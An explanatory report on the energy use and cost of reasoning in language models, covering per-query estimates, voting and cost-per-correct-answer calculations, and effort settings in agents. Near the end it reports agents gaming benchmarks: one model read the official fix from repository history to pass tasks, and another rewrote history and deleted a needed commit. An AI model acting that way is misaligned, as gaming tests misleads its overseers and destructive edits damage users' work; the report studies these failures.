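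The estimates agree fairly well with measurements on busy servers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is 0.39 Wh, and ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for the GPUs alone. This agreement is less impressive because the estimated ranges are wide. For R1, the middle half of the values runs from 4.29 to 21.7 Wh.

In the estimates, output grows about 17-fold between the short and the long queries but energy only 13-fold, so the energy per token falls. One reason is that reading the prompt is a smaller share of the work in a long query. Another is that Oviedo and colleagues assumed that long answers run at the same speed as those in the speed tests, which covered outputs of up to about 4,000 tokens. They acknowledge that servers slow down as the caches grow, so the true energy of very long answers is probably higher. In the abstract of the published version, they list lower concurrency as one cause of the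 increase in energy, although their model only partly captures this.

The model also shows why multiplying the median by the number of queries doesn't give the total energy use. For a billion short queries a day, a median of 0.31 Wh would give 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.73 GWh. Their total is higher because a few very long answers raise the average well above the median, and because it includes another 31% for idle capacity, spare machines and networking. If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and the long queries use about three fifths of it.

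### The AI Energy Score tests

AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, compares open models under identical conditions. Each model answers 1,000 prompts one at a time on H100s, and the project repeats the test ten times. The score counts only GPU energy. In December 2025 the project added results for reasoning. Its leaderboard lists these results per 1,000 prompts, so 1,000 Wh means 1 Wh per answer.

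Two versions of the same news article gave different averages for the increase. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gave 100-fold on 4 December, and the version *Fortune* carried a day later (Metz and Bass, 2025) gave 30-fold.

The 30-fold figure is better supported. The two versions also differ on a slimmed-down DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning on. A summary of the earlier text by the news aggregator AllMind gives 308,186 Wh per 1,000 prompts, while Metz and Bass give 7,626. The larger number is far above the highest value on AI Energy Score's own leaderboard, which includes the December 2025 tests. That value was 342,822 times the lowest, 0.06 Wh, or about 20,600 Wh. An error in the DeepSeek result probably inflated the first average.

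The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.012 Wh | 0.55 Wh | 46-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1, slimmed-down version | 0.05 Wh | 7.6 Wh | 153-fold |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.018 Wh | 9.5 Wh | 514-fold |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.018 Wh | 12.8 Wh | 697-fold |

The largest increases come from extremely short answers in the first column. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model with about 14 billion weights, used 66 J per answer with reasoning off. An H100 drawing an assumed 300 watts would use that much energy in 0.22 seconds, long enough to read the weights about 26 times, so the answers can have had only a few dozen tokens. In another comparison that Fortuna and colleagues cite, the same model wrote 6,780 tokens and the ordinary Phi-4 wrote 378, an 18-fold difference. The increase from a normal direct answer to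 one with reasoning is probably closer to 18-fold than to 514-fold.

Reasoning is not the only cause of the difference. The leaderboard's reasoning results include gemma-3-4b-pt, a base model without a reasoning mode, whose energy use rose from 0.034 to 11.8 Wh per answer. This suggests that the reasoning test also allowed or prompted models to write longer answers.

OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model always reasons, so the project compared its effort settings. According to Metz and Bass, the model used 5.3 Wh per answer at low effort and 8.5 Wh at high effort, an increase of only 60%.

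### Measurement boundary and load

Two accurate measurements of the energy used for the same answer can differ by a factor of two because they include different equipment. In the Blackwell test, a reasoning token used 17.5 J counting only the GPUs and 29.8 J counting the whole server. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the total would be 35.8 J. Luo and colleagues found that GPU readings alone left out 41% to 45% of the server's energy across all their tests. This share depends on the machine, and theirs had two powerful CPUs for only two GPUs.

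AI Energy Score deliberately leaves out the energy used by processors, memory, networking and storage, so that the choice of processor doesn't affect its ranking of models. Its documentation recommends adding these to the measured energy and multiplying the sum by the PUE. This larger figure is the one needed to work out an answer's effect on the electricity supply.

Load can matter far more than the boundary. The Blackwell server used 32 times as much energy per token for a single request as at full load. Two projects found a similar gap for Llama 3.1 70B. AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh per answer with one request at a time, and ML.ENERGY measured 0.04 Wh on a busy server. Both counted only GPUs and stored each weight in two bytes, but their prompts and software differed.

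Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates from lightly loaded or poorly optimised servers overstate the energy use of large commercial services by 4 to 20 times. They include de Vries's 2023 estimate of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query among these. However, the higher measurements are realistic for someone who runs a model on their own computer, where one request at a time is normal.

| Answer | Output tokens | Equipment included | Load | Energy |
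|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, median prompt (Google) | Not published | Data centre | Commercial service | 0.24 Wh |
| ChatGPT, average query (Altman) | Not published | Not published | Commercial service | 0.34 Wh |
| Large models, short query (Oviedo and colleagues) | Median 300 | Server and cooling | Full, modelled | 0.31 Wh |
| Large models, long query (Oviedo and colleagues) | Median 5,000 | Server and cooling | Full, modelled | 3.91 Wh |
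| DeepSeek-R1 on B200s (ML.ENERGY) | Average 11,287 | GPUs | Many requests | 7.45 Wh |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AIME problem (Luo and colleagues) | Average 10,506 | Server | One request | 87.0 Wh |

The last two rows have outputs of similar length, yet the much smaller model used almost 12 times as much energy. Counting only the GPUs would reduce Luo and colleagues' figure to 51 Wh, still about seven times that for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the remaining difference comes from load, and some from the type of GPU.

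These conditions affect the ratio of energy use with and without reasoning less than they affect the absolute figures. If the two answers each run alone on the same machine, the energy ratio is close to the ratio of their lengths. On a busy server it can be higher, because the longer answer also reduces the number of requests the server can process at once.

### Closed models in 2026

Outsiders can measure how fast a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra writes and see how many output tokens the provider bills. They don't know how many weights the model uses per token, which chips it runs on, or how many requests share those chips. The carbon reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers don't fill this gap, because they combine all of a customer's workloads and don't list energy or tokens by model.

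Speed alone is a weak guide to energy. A model may generate text quickly because it is small, which lowers the energy per token, or because few requests share the server, which raises it. It may also be fast because a draft model proposes tokens for it to check. Even so, Oviedo and colleagues list a plausible estimate for GPT-4o, 0.42 Wh for 300 tokens, that was derived from the speed users see.

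Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, current version September 2026) uses speed together with measurements of open models to estimate the energy use of closed models. The group measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs with over 425 million tokens. For each closed model, it finds the open models whose performance matches most closely and estimates the likely energy per token from their measured power curves. The result includes the server, idle capacity and cooling, with a default PUE of 1.45. That PUE is above the range that Oviedo and colleagues consider typical of large operators, and by itself makes the result about 20% higher than a PUE of 1.2 would.

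CLEER is probably the most systematic public estimate for closed models, but its accuracy depends on how well it matches them to open ones. A closed model could perform like an open one and still run on different chips at a different concurrency. The dashboard also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens in a typical chat or agent session, so it compares energy per token and makes a model that reasons at length look more efficient than it is. To compare energy per answer, a user has to multiply the energy per token by the number of tokens each model writes.

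For the most capable models, even that gives only a rough range. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 could write about 24,000 tokens in the time before its answer began. This reasoning would use about 9 Wh at 1.3 J per token, as in ML.ENERGY's test of DeepSeek-V3, or 53 Wh at 8 J per token, as in the calculation for DeepSeek-R1 on H100s. Both per-token values come from open models that may differ greatly from Fable in size. Google's and Altman's figures are no better a guide, because they date from 2025 and refer to typical queries. Such figures can also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold within a year.

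## How much accuracy the extra energy and tokens buy

Longer reasoning and repeated sampling are worth the extra energy and tokens only if they turn wrong answers into right ones. This tradeoff is easiest to calculate for voting, because each vote uses about the same amount of both and the accuracy follows from probability theory.

### Majority votes on a two-way question

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question n times, where n is odd, and each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

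P(n) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. With three votes and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

The table applies the formula to three models. The first is right 60% of the time on every question, and the second is right 40% of the time on every question. The third averages 60%, like the first, but it is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest.

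| Votes | 60% on every question | 40% on every question | 70% on most questions, 30% on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% | 74% |

Each additional vote adds less accuracy than the one before. For the model that is right 60% of the time on every question, going from one vote to five adds about 2 percentage points per vote, and going from 11 to 21 adds about 0.7 per vote. If a model is right less than 50% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, because the more common answer is wrong and additional votes make it more likely to win.

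The last column shows the effect of shared errors. On a quarter of the questions, the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, so no number of votes can raise its accuracy above 75%. Such errors are normal, since all the votes come from the same model with the same training. If a model always gave the same answer to a question, voting would not change its accuracy.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with 30% of the votes if the rest are scattered among wrong answers. This is probably why taking 40 votes slightly improved UL2-20B's accuracy on GSM8K, even though the model was nearly always wrong. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

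### Cost per correct answer and cost per extra point

One way to combine accuracy and cost is to divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this as

cost-of-pass = C / R,

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it is right. If attempts are independent, a system needs 1/R of them on average to get one correct answer. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

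The *marginal cost* is the additional cost of each percentage point gained when moving from a cheaper option to a more accurate one:

marginal cost = (C₂ − C₁) / (accuracy₂ − accuracy₁).

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, shows how differently the two measures treat reasoning. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, ran the same weights with reasoning switched off and on:

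| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.0% | 77.1% |
| Tokens per question | 1,943 | 8,728 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 3,666 | 11,320 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 24.1 points and used 6,785 more tokens per question, or about 280 per point gained. Without reasoning, the model got 53 out of 100 questions right, using about 3,700 tokens per correct answer. Reasoning added 24 correct answers, each requiring about 28,000 more tokens.

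One reasoned answer uses as many tokens as four or five direct answers, which could instead be put to a majority vote. On two-way questions, a vote among five answers that are each right 53% of the time raises accuracy to only 56%. Voting would help more on questions where the wrong answers differ from one another, but the gain would have to be much larger to match the reasoned answer.

Qwen3-4B uses about three times as many tokens per correct answer with reasoning on as with it off. But this measure favours models that write little, because the only penalty for a wrong answer is the tokens it used. A program that guesses at random among four options, writing one token per guess, would be wrong three times out of four but would average four tokens per correct answer, which no reasoning model could match.

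The comparison must also include any damage a wrong answer does. In this example, reasoning is worth its cost if the damage from one wrong answer exceeds the cost of about 28,000 tokens, which is 28 cents at the opening example's price of 10 dollars per million output tokens. Reasoning is therefore easy to justify for a bank transfer but not for sorting holiday photos.

### When retrying is possible

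Dividing by the success rate assumes that the system keeps trying until it gets a right answer, which requires a way to recognise one, such as program tests or a proof checker. Someone who asks for a historical date usually has no such check.

Hariri and colleagues point out that an incomplete checker can let through more wrong answers as the number of attempts grows. If a second model scores the attempts, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to owe its score to that model's flaws. Accuracy can then fall as the system makes more attempts.

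Retrying also works only if the model has some chance of answering the particular question correctly, which can't be determined from an average. Suppose Qwen3-4B's 53% came from two equally large groups of questions, one that it answers correctly 96% of the time and another 10% of the time. The easy questions would need 1.04 attempts on average and the hard ones 10. Overall, that averages 5.5 attempts, or about 10,700 tokens per question, instead of the 3,666 calculated from the average success rate. The figure for reasoning would also rise if its success rate varied between questions.

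Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost for each problem separately. They also estimate what a human expert would charge and use the expert's price wherever it is lower than the model's, which keeps the cost finite when no model succeeds.

In one study, majority votes among three or four answers did not lower the cost per correct answer on any of six benchmarks. If every answer costs the same, voting cannot lower it. A vote among k answers costs k times as much as a single answer but is at most k times as likely to be right, because at least one of the k answers must be right. Voting makes sense when nobody can check the answers and a wrong one is expensive. Self-refinement cut the cost per correct answer by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but saved nothing on the four mathematics benchmarks.

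### Reasoning on and off in 44 pairs

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared accuracy with measured energy for 86 open models, counting each number format of a model separately. The models came out between July 2024 and August 2026 and have from 0.8 billion to 400 billion weights. The seven benchmarks covered instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, contest mathematics, programming and tool use. The six hardware platforms ranged from a single gaming GPU to a server with eight H100s.

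Every server had more requests waiting than it could process at once. Yang and Armour measured only GPU energy and left out the start and end of each run, when the servers were less busy. They reported score and energy separately because a ratio of the two can favor a model that uses little energy but gives poor answers.

In 44 cases, the same weights were run on the same hardware with reasoning off and on. Reasoning raised the average score over the seven benchmarks by a median of 4.5 points (mean 6.3) and multiplied the energy used by 3.7 on average. At the median gain, each added point took extra energy equal to about 0.6 of a complete run without reasoning. Eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with reasoning on.

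Models that already scored well without reasoning gained less from it (a rank correlation of −0.69). Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that scores 85 has less room to improve than one that scores 50.

### Answers that reach the length limit

Yang and Armour limited the output to between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit before stating a result. Reasoning raised the average share of responses cut off this way from 3% to 17%. These responses are the worst outcome for efficiency because they use the maximum number of tokens and get no credit.

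To estimate how much the limit mattered, Yang and Armour divided each score by the share of responses that finished. For example, if a model answers 48 of 100 questions correctly and runs out of tokens on 40, its score rises from 48% to 80%, because it finished only 60 questions. The adjusted score is an upper bound because it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the unfinished questions, which are probably harder.

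Reasoning lowered scores most for four Qwen configurations, and the output limit cut off between 25% and 62% of their responses. Corrected for these cutoffs, they would have scored between 78 and 88, so much of their loss came from the limit rather than from worse reasoning.

A very low token limit can make a strong model fail every problem. Zeng and colleagues tested some large models with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, averaged 2,048 tokens on AIME problems and solved none of them, presumably because every response was cut off.

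### Differences between model families

The gain from reasoning depended far more on who trained the model than on the hardware. The median change was +20.6 points for Nvidia's Nemotron models, +12.0 for Z.ai's GLM models and −0.7 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Eight of the 14 Qwen pairs scored lower with reasoning, and these were the only losses among the 44 pairs.

The length limit explains part of the difference from the 24.1 points that Qwen3-4B gained in the earlier example. Another likely reason is that newer Qwen models reason at length even with reasoning mode off. In Luo and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B wrote almost 6,000 tokens per AIME problem without it. Turning the mode on then makes already long reasoning longer, so there is less accuracy to gain. The tasks also differ. Yang and Armour's average includes instruction following and tool use, whereas Zeng and colleagues do not name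 the benchmarks behind their two figures.

### Larger limits and late tokens

Yang and Armour repeated the contest mathematics (AIME 2026) and programming (LiveCodeBench) tests on four reasoning models, with limits from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit above 32,000 added 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 and 6 to 21 points on LiveCodeBench, and took 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy.

The energy used per extra point varied widely between models. With the last doubling of the token limit, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh more for each additional AIME point, and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh more. On LiveCodeBench, they used 5 and 1,869 Wh more, respectively. The models differ in size and ran on different hardware, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps of more than two hundredfold. A model that had nearly finished most of its answers needs few extra tokens to complete them, while another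 may use all the added tokens without reaching a result.

The token limit also changed the ranking. On AIME 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the four models at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. A reasoning model's benchmark score therefore means little unless the token limit is also known.

Tokens in the last part of the longest responses took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000, because the server could fit fewer requests at once as their caches grew. Speed fell to 19–46% of its initial value, while the GPUs still drew at least 78% of their initial power. Doubling the length of a long answer therefore more than doubles the energy it uses, even though the later tokens help with fewer and fewer problems.

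### The price of the last few points

To compare models, Yang and Armour sorted them into three groups by how much memory they need and drew a Pareto frontier of score against energy for each group. Only 21 of the 82 configurations lay on a frontier. For each of the rest, another configuration in the same group scored at least as well with less energy, and the median energy difference was between 2.6-fold and 4.8-fold. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 Wh per benchmark run, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh.

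A reasoning configuration had the highest score in every group, but a configuration without reasoning always came within five points of it using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Of the 21 configurations on the frontiers, 15 did not use reasoning. For most uses, an efficient model without reasoning gets close to the best result.

Energy per correct answer varies as widely. Among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of the AIME problems, it ranged from 1.5 Wh with gpt-oss-120b at medium effort to 50 Wh with GLM-4.7. These two ran on different hardware, so the difference is not due to the model alone. A configuration that solved almost no problems used 815 Wh per correct answer, because its energy use was divided by a success rate near zero.

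Yang and Armour detected no trend in models' energy use per point of score over the two years of releases. New versions without reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than their direct predecessors at about the same energy, while new versions with reasoning used 6% less energy than theirs but scored 1.3 points lower.

### Tokens as a measure of energy

Many comparisons, including OckBench, use the number of tokens as a stand-in for cost. Yang and Armour tested whether token counts also predict energy use by comparing pairs of models. The model that wrote more tokens used less energy in 18% to 24% of pairs. Random guessing would be wrong in 50%, so token counts do help predict energy use, but they are too crude for choosing between two similar models.

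Estimating energy from token counts can produce large errors because energy per token varied 3-fold to 10-fold between models, even with the extremes left out. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed by a factor of 23. When Yang and Armour drew frontiers using tokens instead of energy, the token frontiers included only 10 of the 25 configurations on the corresponding energy frontiers. The number of weights was an even worse predictor of energy than the number of tokens.

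### Eight-bit weights and other hardware

Developers often publish a second version of a model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. In 28 matched pairs, the 8-bit version used 27% less energy on average, and it used less in all but one pair. The median change in score was −0.15 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Halving the size of the weights didn't halve the energy, probably because reading the weights is only part of the work on a busy server.

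Eight-bit weights are therefore among the few savings that barely reduce accuracy. However, an 8-bit model with reasoning would still use about 2.7 times as much energy as a 16-bit model without it.

Changing the hardware multiplied energy use by 0.5 to 2.2 but left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Someone choosing a model can therefore rely on a ranking from another machine, but not on that machine's absolute energy figures. Electricity is a small part of the expense. At equal speed, the hardware cost about $24,000 to $34,000, and a year of electricity for the GPUs cost $500 to $1,700.

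### A small model that reasons or a large one that doesn't

A developer who wants more accuracy can either let a small model reason or switch to a larger one. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, compared these options on A100 GPUs, with 16 requests at a time. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and versions of the same models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output.

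On mathematics, reasoning was a better use of energy than a larger model. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion weights without reasoning raised accuracy by 4.8 points, while adding reasoning to the smallest model raised it by 34.3 points for a similar amount of energy. On MATH-500, the smallest model with reasoning solved 83.2% of problems using 135 Wh for the whole test, while the largest without reasoning solved 45.7% using 425 Wh.

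This comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. Jin and colleagues describe the models without reasoning as having had no such additional training, and those models' answers were typically only about 200 tokens long. A version trained to write out ordinary solutions would have been a stronger baseline.

For programming, whether a larger model or reasoning was the more energy-efficient way to gain accuracy depended on how much accuracy the developer needed. Switching from the smallest model to the 7-billion-weight model raised accuracy by 16.8 points and reduced energy use by 40%. Adding reasoning to the smallest model raised accuracy by about as much but increased energy use by 57%. At higher accuracy, the 7-billion-weight model with reasoning gained more accuracy per watt-hour than the 32-billion-weight model without it.

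Reasoning can also waste a lot of energy. On HumanEval, where a direct answer can solve a problem in a few lines, it multiplied the 7-billion-weight model's energy use by 97. On average, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 in mathematics and by 10.4 in programming.

Voting among five samples used 2.0 times as much energy as a single sample in programming and 2.6 times as much in mathematics, with little gain in accuracy. The increase was less than fivefold because the GPUs had spare capacity to process the extra samples together. On a saturated server, it would be closer to fivefold. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to models that are right less than half of the time, but that explanation holds strictly only for questions with two possible answers.

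Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, came to the opposite conclusion about small models. They tested Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When prompted to write a chain of thought, the model used 123 to 156 times as much energy as when it answered directly. A Llama model with 8 billion weights used only 36% to 65% more energy than the small one when both answered directly, and its direct answers were more accurate than the small model's chain-of-thought answers in all eight groups of subjects.

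Two differences between the studies explain their disagreement. Wilhelm and colleagues only prompted their small model to reason, while Jin and colleagues used models trained for it. The direct answers on MMLU were also a single letter, so any reasoning used many times more tokens by comparison. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics tests, even the direct answers had about 200 tokens. Reasoning in a small model seems most efficient when developers have trained the model for it and the problem needs written work anyway.

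### Which tasks gain from reasoning

Reasoning helps most when an answer takes several steps to work out, but generating more text will not supply a fact that the model never learned.

Erol and colleagues measured this using prices. For each benchmark, they found the lowest cost per correct answer with all models and the human expert available, then recalculated it without one class of models. The table shows how much each class lowered the cost. Small models are those that cost less than a dollar per million tokens. GPQA Diamond tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, and BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

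| Benchmark | Small models | Large models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BBQ | 75.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 50.4% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.7% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 81.0% |

Reasoning models saved most of the cost on contest mathematics but nothing on addition or questions about stereotypes. All classes of model were accurate at addition, so the cheapest was the best choice. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and both prices and abilities have changed greatly since. The order of the tasks has probably changed less than the percentages.

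The results by subject in Wilhelm and colleagues' test only partly fit this pattern. A chain of thought raised accuracy from 11% to 31% in mathematics and from 47% to 60% in sociology, but only from 44% to 45% in the humanities and from 40% to 42% in economics. The gain in mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among the four options would get 25% right. The direct answers were worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with how the model answered, and the chain of thought raised accuracy to only slightly above chance.

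Jin and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on tests of common sense and factual knowledge. The smallest ordinary model beat the reasoning versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. But these tests asked for a single output token, and the reasoning versions used only 8% more energy than the ordinary ones, so they can have done little if any reasoning. It is more likely that training for reasoning harmed the models' direct answers than that reasoning fails on such questions.

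More recent evidence suggests that models write far more than they need, especially on questions of knowledge. Zeng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B to write less and tested it on four benchmarks in general knowledge, law and science. It averaged 935 tokens instead of 4,401 and scored 60.6%, compared with 59.6% for the original. On four mathematics benchmarks, token use fell by a smaller proportion, from 6,132 to 1,886, and the score dropped slightly, from 62.4% to 61.0%.

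The gain in accuracy depends on a problem's difficulty as well as its subject. A Microsoft study, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), found that models trained to reason did better on every task it covered, but that the gains shrank as the tasks became more complex. In Yang and Armour's tests, the gains were smallest for models that already scored well without reasoning. These findings suggest that reasoning improves accuracy most on problems of middling difficulty for a given model, which it often gets wrong when it answers immediately but can solve by working through them.

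## Effort settings and the bill in commercial models and agents

Reasoning helps most on problems of moderate difficulty, so it is useful to adjust how much a model reasons. Commercial models offer an effort setting for this, which the user's software sends with the request as a word such as none, low, medium, high, extra high or max. The setting changes how much reasoning the model writes, but not its weights or the price per token. In an agent, the setting applies to every call in the task and also changes how much the model plans and how often it uses tools.

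### How developers implement effort

"Effort" can refer to different mechanisms. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compiled what developers have published about them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction in the prompt that names the effort level. With Alibaba's Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning once the model has used up its budget. Other developers penalised token use during training. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling an effort value during reinforcement learning, along with a penalty for every token. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 when an attempt exceeded the problem's token budget, and DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and distilled them into V4.

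Training a model to follow effort levels only makes it tend toward shorter answers at low effort, so it can still write a long one unless an enforced budget sets a hard limit. Training on length also doesn't guarantee that a model at high effort will solve every problem it solves at low effort.

Developers disclose much less about the leading closed models. Sun and colleagues call on providers to specify how many tokens and steps each effort level allows. Without that information, users can't tell whether "high" means a similar amount of reasoning in two models, or even in two versions of the same model.

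The effect of leaving the effort setting out of a request also varies by model. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, checked the documentation of seven models in July 2026. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 defaulted to high. But Opus 4.8 used its reasoning mode only if the request turned it on, whereas Fable 5 always reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort setting.

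### Accuracy at each setting

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the same tasks at every effort level except the closed models' maximum, which was too expensive. Four models were closed (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5) and four were open (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts at each) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions, four attempts at each), needed one model call per attempt. The models also worked as agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and on 44 software repairs taken from SWE-Bench Pro, with one attempt per task at each effort setting.

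The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate of the three OpenAI models on most of these tests, were:

| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

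On all four benchmarks, more than half of the improvement came from raising the setting from none to low. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from the higher settings, rising from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at extra high on AIME. Some models' scores did not rise consistently with the effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 79.7% of the AIME problems with reasoning off and 72.3% at low effort, probably because it worked through the problems in its visible answer when it had no separate reasoning. Inkling did best on Terminal-Bench with reasoning off.

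Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) also found diminishing returns in a larger sweep. In *GIM*, they ran 11 models at several effort levels each on 820 original problems that combine different kinds of everyday reasoning. In several model families, the gap between the lowest and highest level was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring families of leading models. But they treated empty and cut-off responses as missing data, not as wrong answers. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it makes high effort look better than it is for a user, who gets no answer in these cases and may still have to pay for the tokens.

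### Tasks lost at higher effort

Raising a model's effort setting can make it fail tasks it solved at a lower setting, even when its total score rises. When Sun and colleagues raised Inkling's effort from low to medium on GPQA Diamond, it solved 16 more questions overall. It newly solved 21, but failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained only five when its effort went from high to extra high. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest settings.

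Sun and colleagues caution that many of these losses may be due to chance rather than higher effort, because each agent ran only once per setting. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time.

To check this, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost tasks at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve when it went from high to extra high. But four runs leave a lot of room for chance. A task that a model solves 20% of the time at either setting would count as lost in 24% of comparisons, and Sun and colleagues describe the rate of losses as comparable to chance.

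The test rules may also have lowered scores at high effort. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a set time, and on SWE-Bench Pro a correct repair counted as a failure if it cost more than 5 dollars.

### The cost of unnecessary effort

The evidence that higher effort wastes money on easy tasks is stronger. For each model and benchmark, Sun and colleagues compared costs on the tasks that the model had solved at every effort setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

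For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Because each call processes the history again, input costs rose from $0.17 to $0.60, almost half of the total increase. An agent's effort setting therefore changes the number of calls as well as the length of each.

Turning reasoning off can increase the number of calls too. In one comparison, on the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high. The input was twelve times as expensive with only four times as many calls, because the later calls had longer histories. On ADE-Bench, Gemma took six times as many turns with reasoning off.

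Agents spent part of the additional effort checking their work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. An agent can also check the wrong thing. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a software repository, and it passed at lower effort. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved change) that the test required.

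GPT-5.6 Sol also used some of its effort to find existing solutions. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's full history, including the official repair. The model read that repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, the success rate was 59.1% at both settings.

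That comparison is imprecise because it used 44 tasks with one run each. In the corrected environment, five of the other seven models still did better at their highest setting than at their lowest reasoning setting, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 did worse. But the result shows that a test with findable answers can greatly exaggerate the value of effort.

### Starting low and retrying

Users rarely know in advance how much effort a task needs, and models are not much better at predicting it. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level based on the task description, the models did not consistently do better than random choice.

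A simple alternative is to start at the lowest reasoning level, check the result, and retry at the highest level only if the check fails. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is

cost at low effort + (1 − p) × cost at high effort.

Trying a task at low effort first, and retrying at high effort only if it fails, costs less on average than a single high-effort attempt if the low-effort cost is below p times the high-effort cost, where p is the low-effort success rate. For example, if a low-effort attempt costs 20 cents and succeeds 60% of the time, and a high-effort attempt costs 1 dollar, the average cost is 60 cents. The true saving is usually smaller, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to cost more at high effort.

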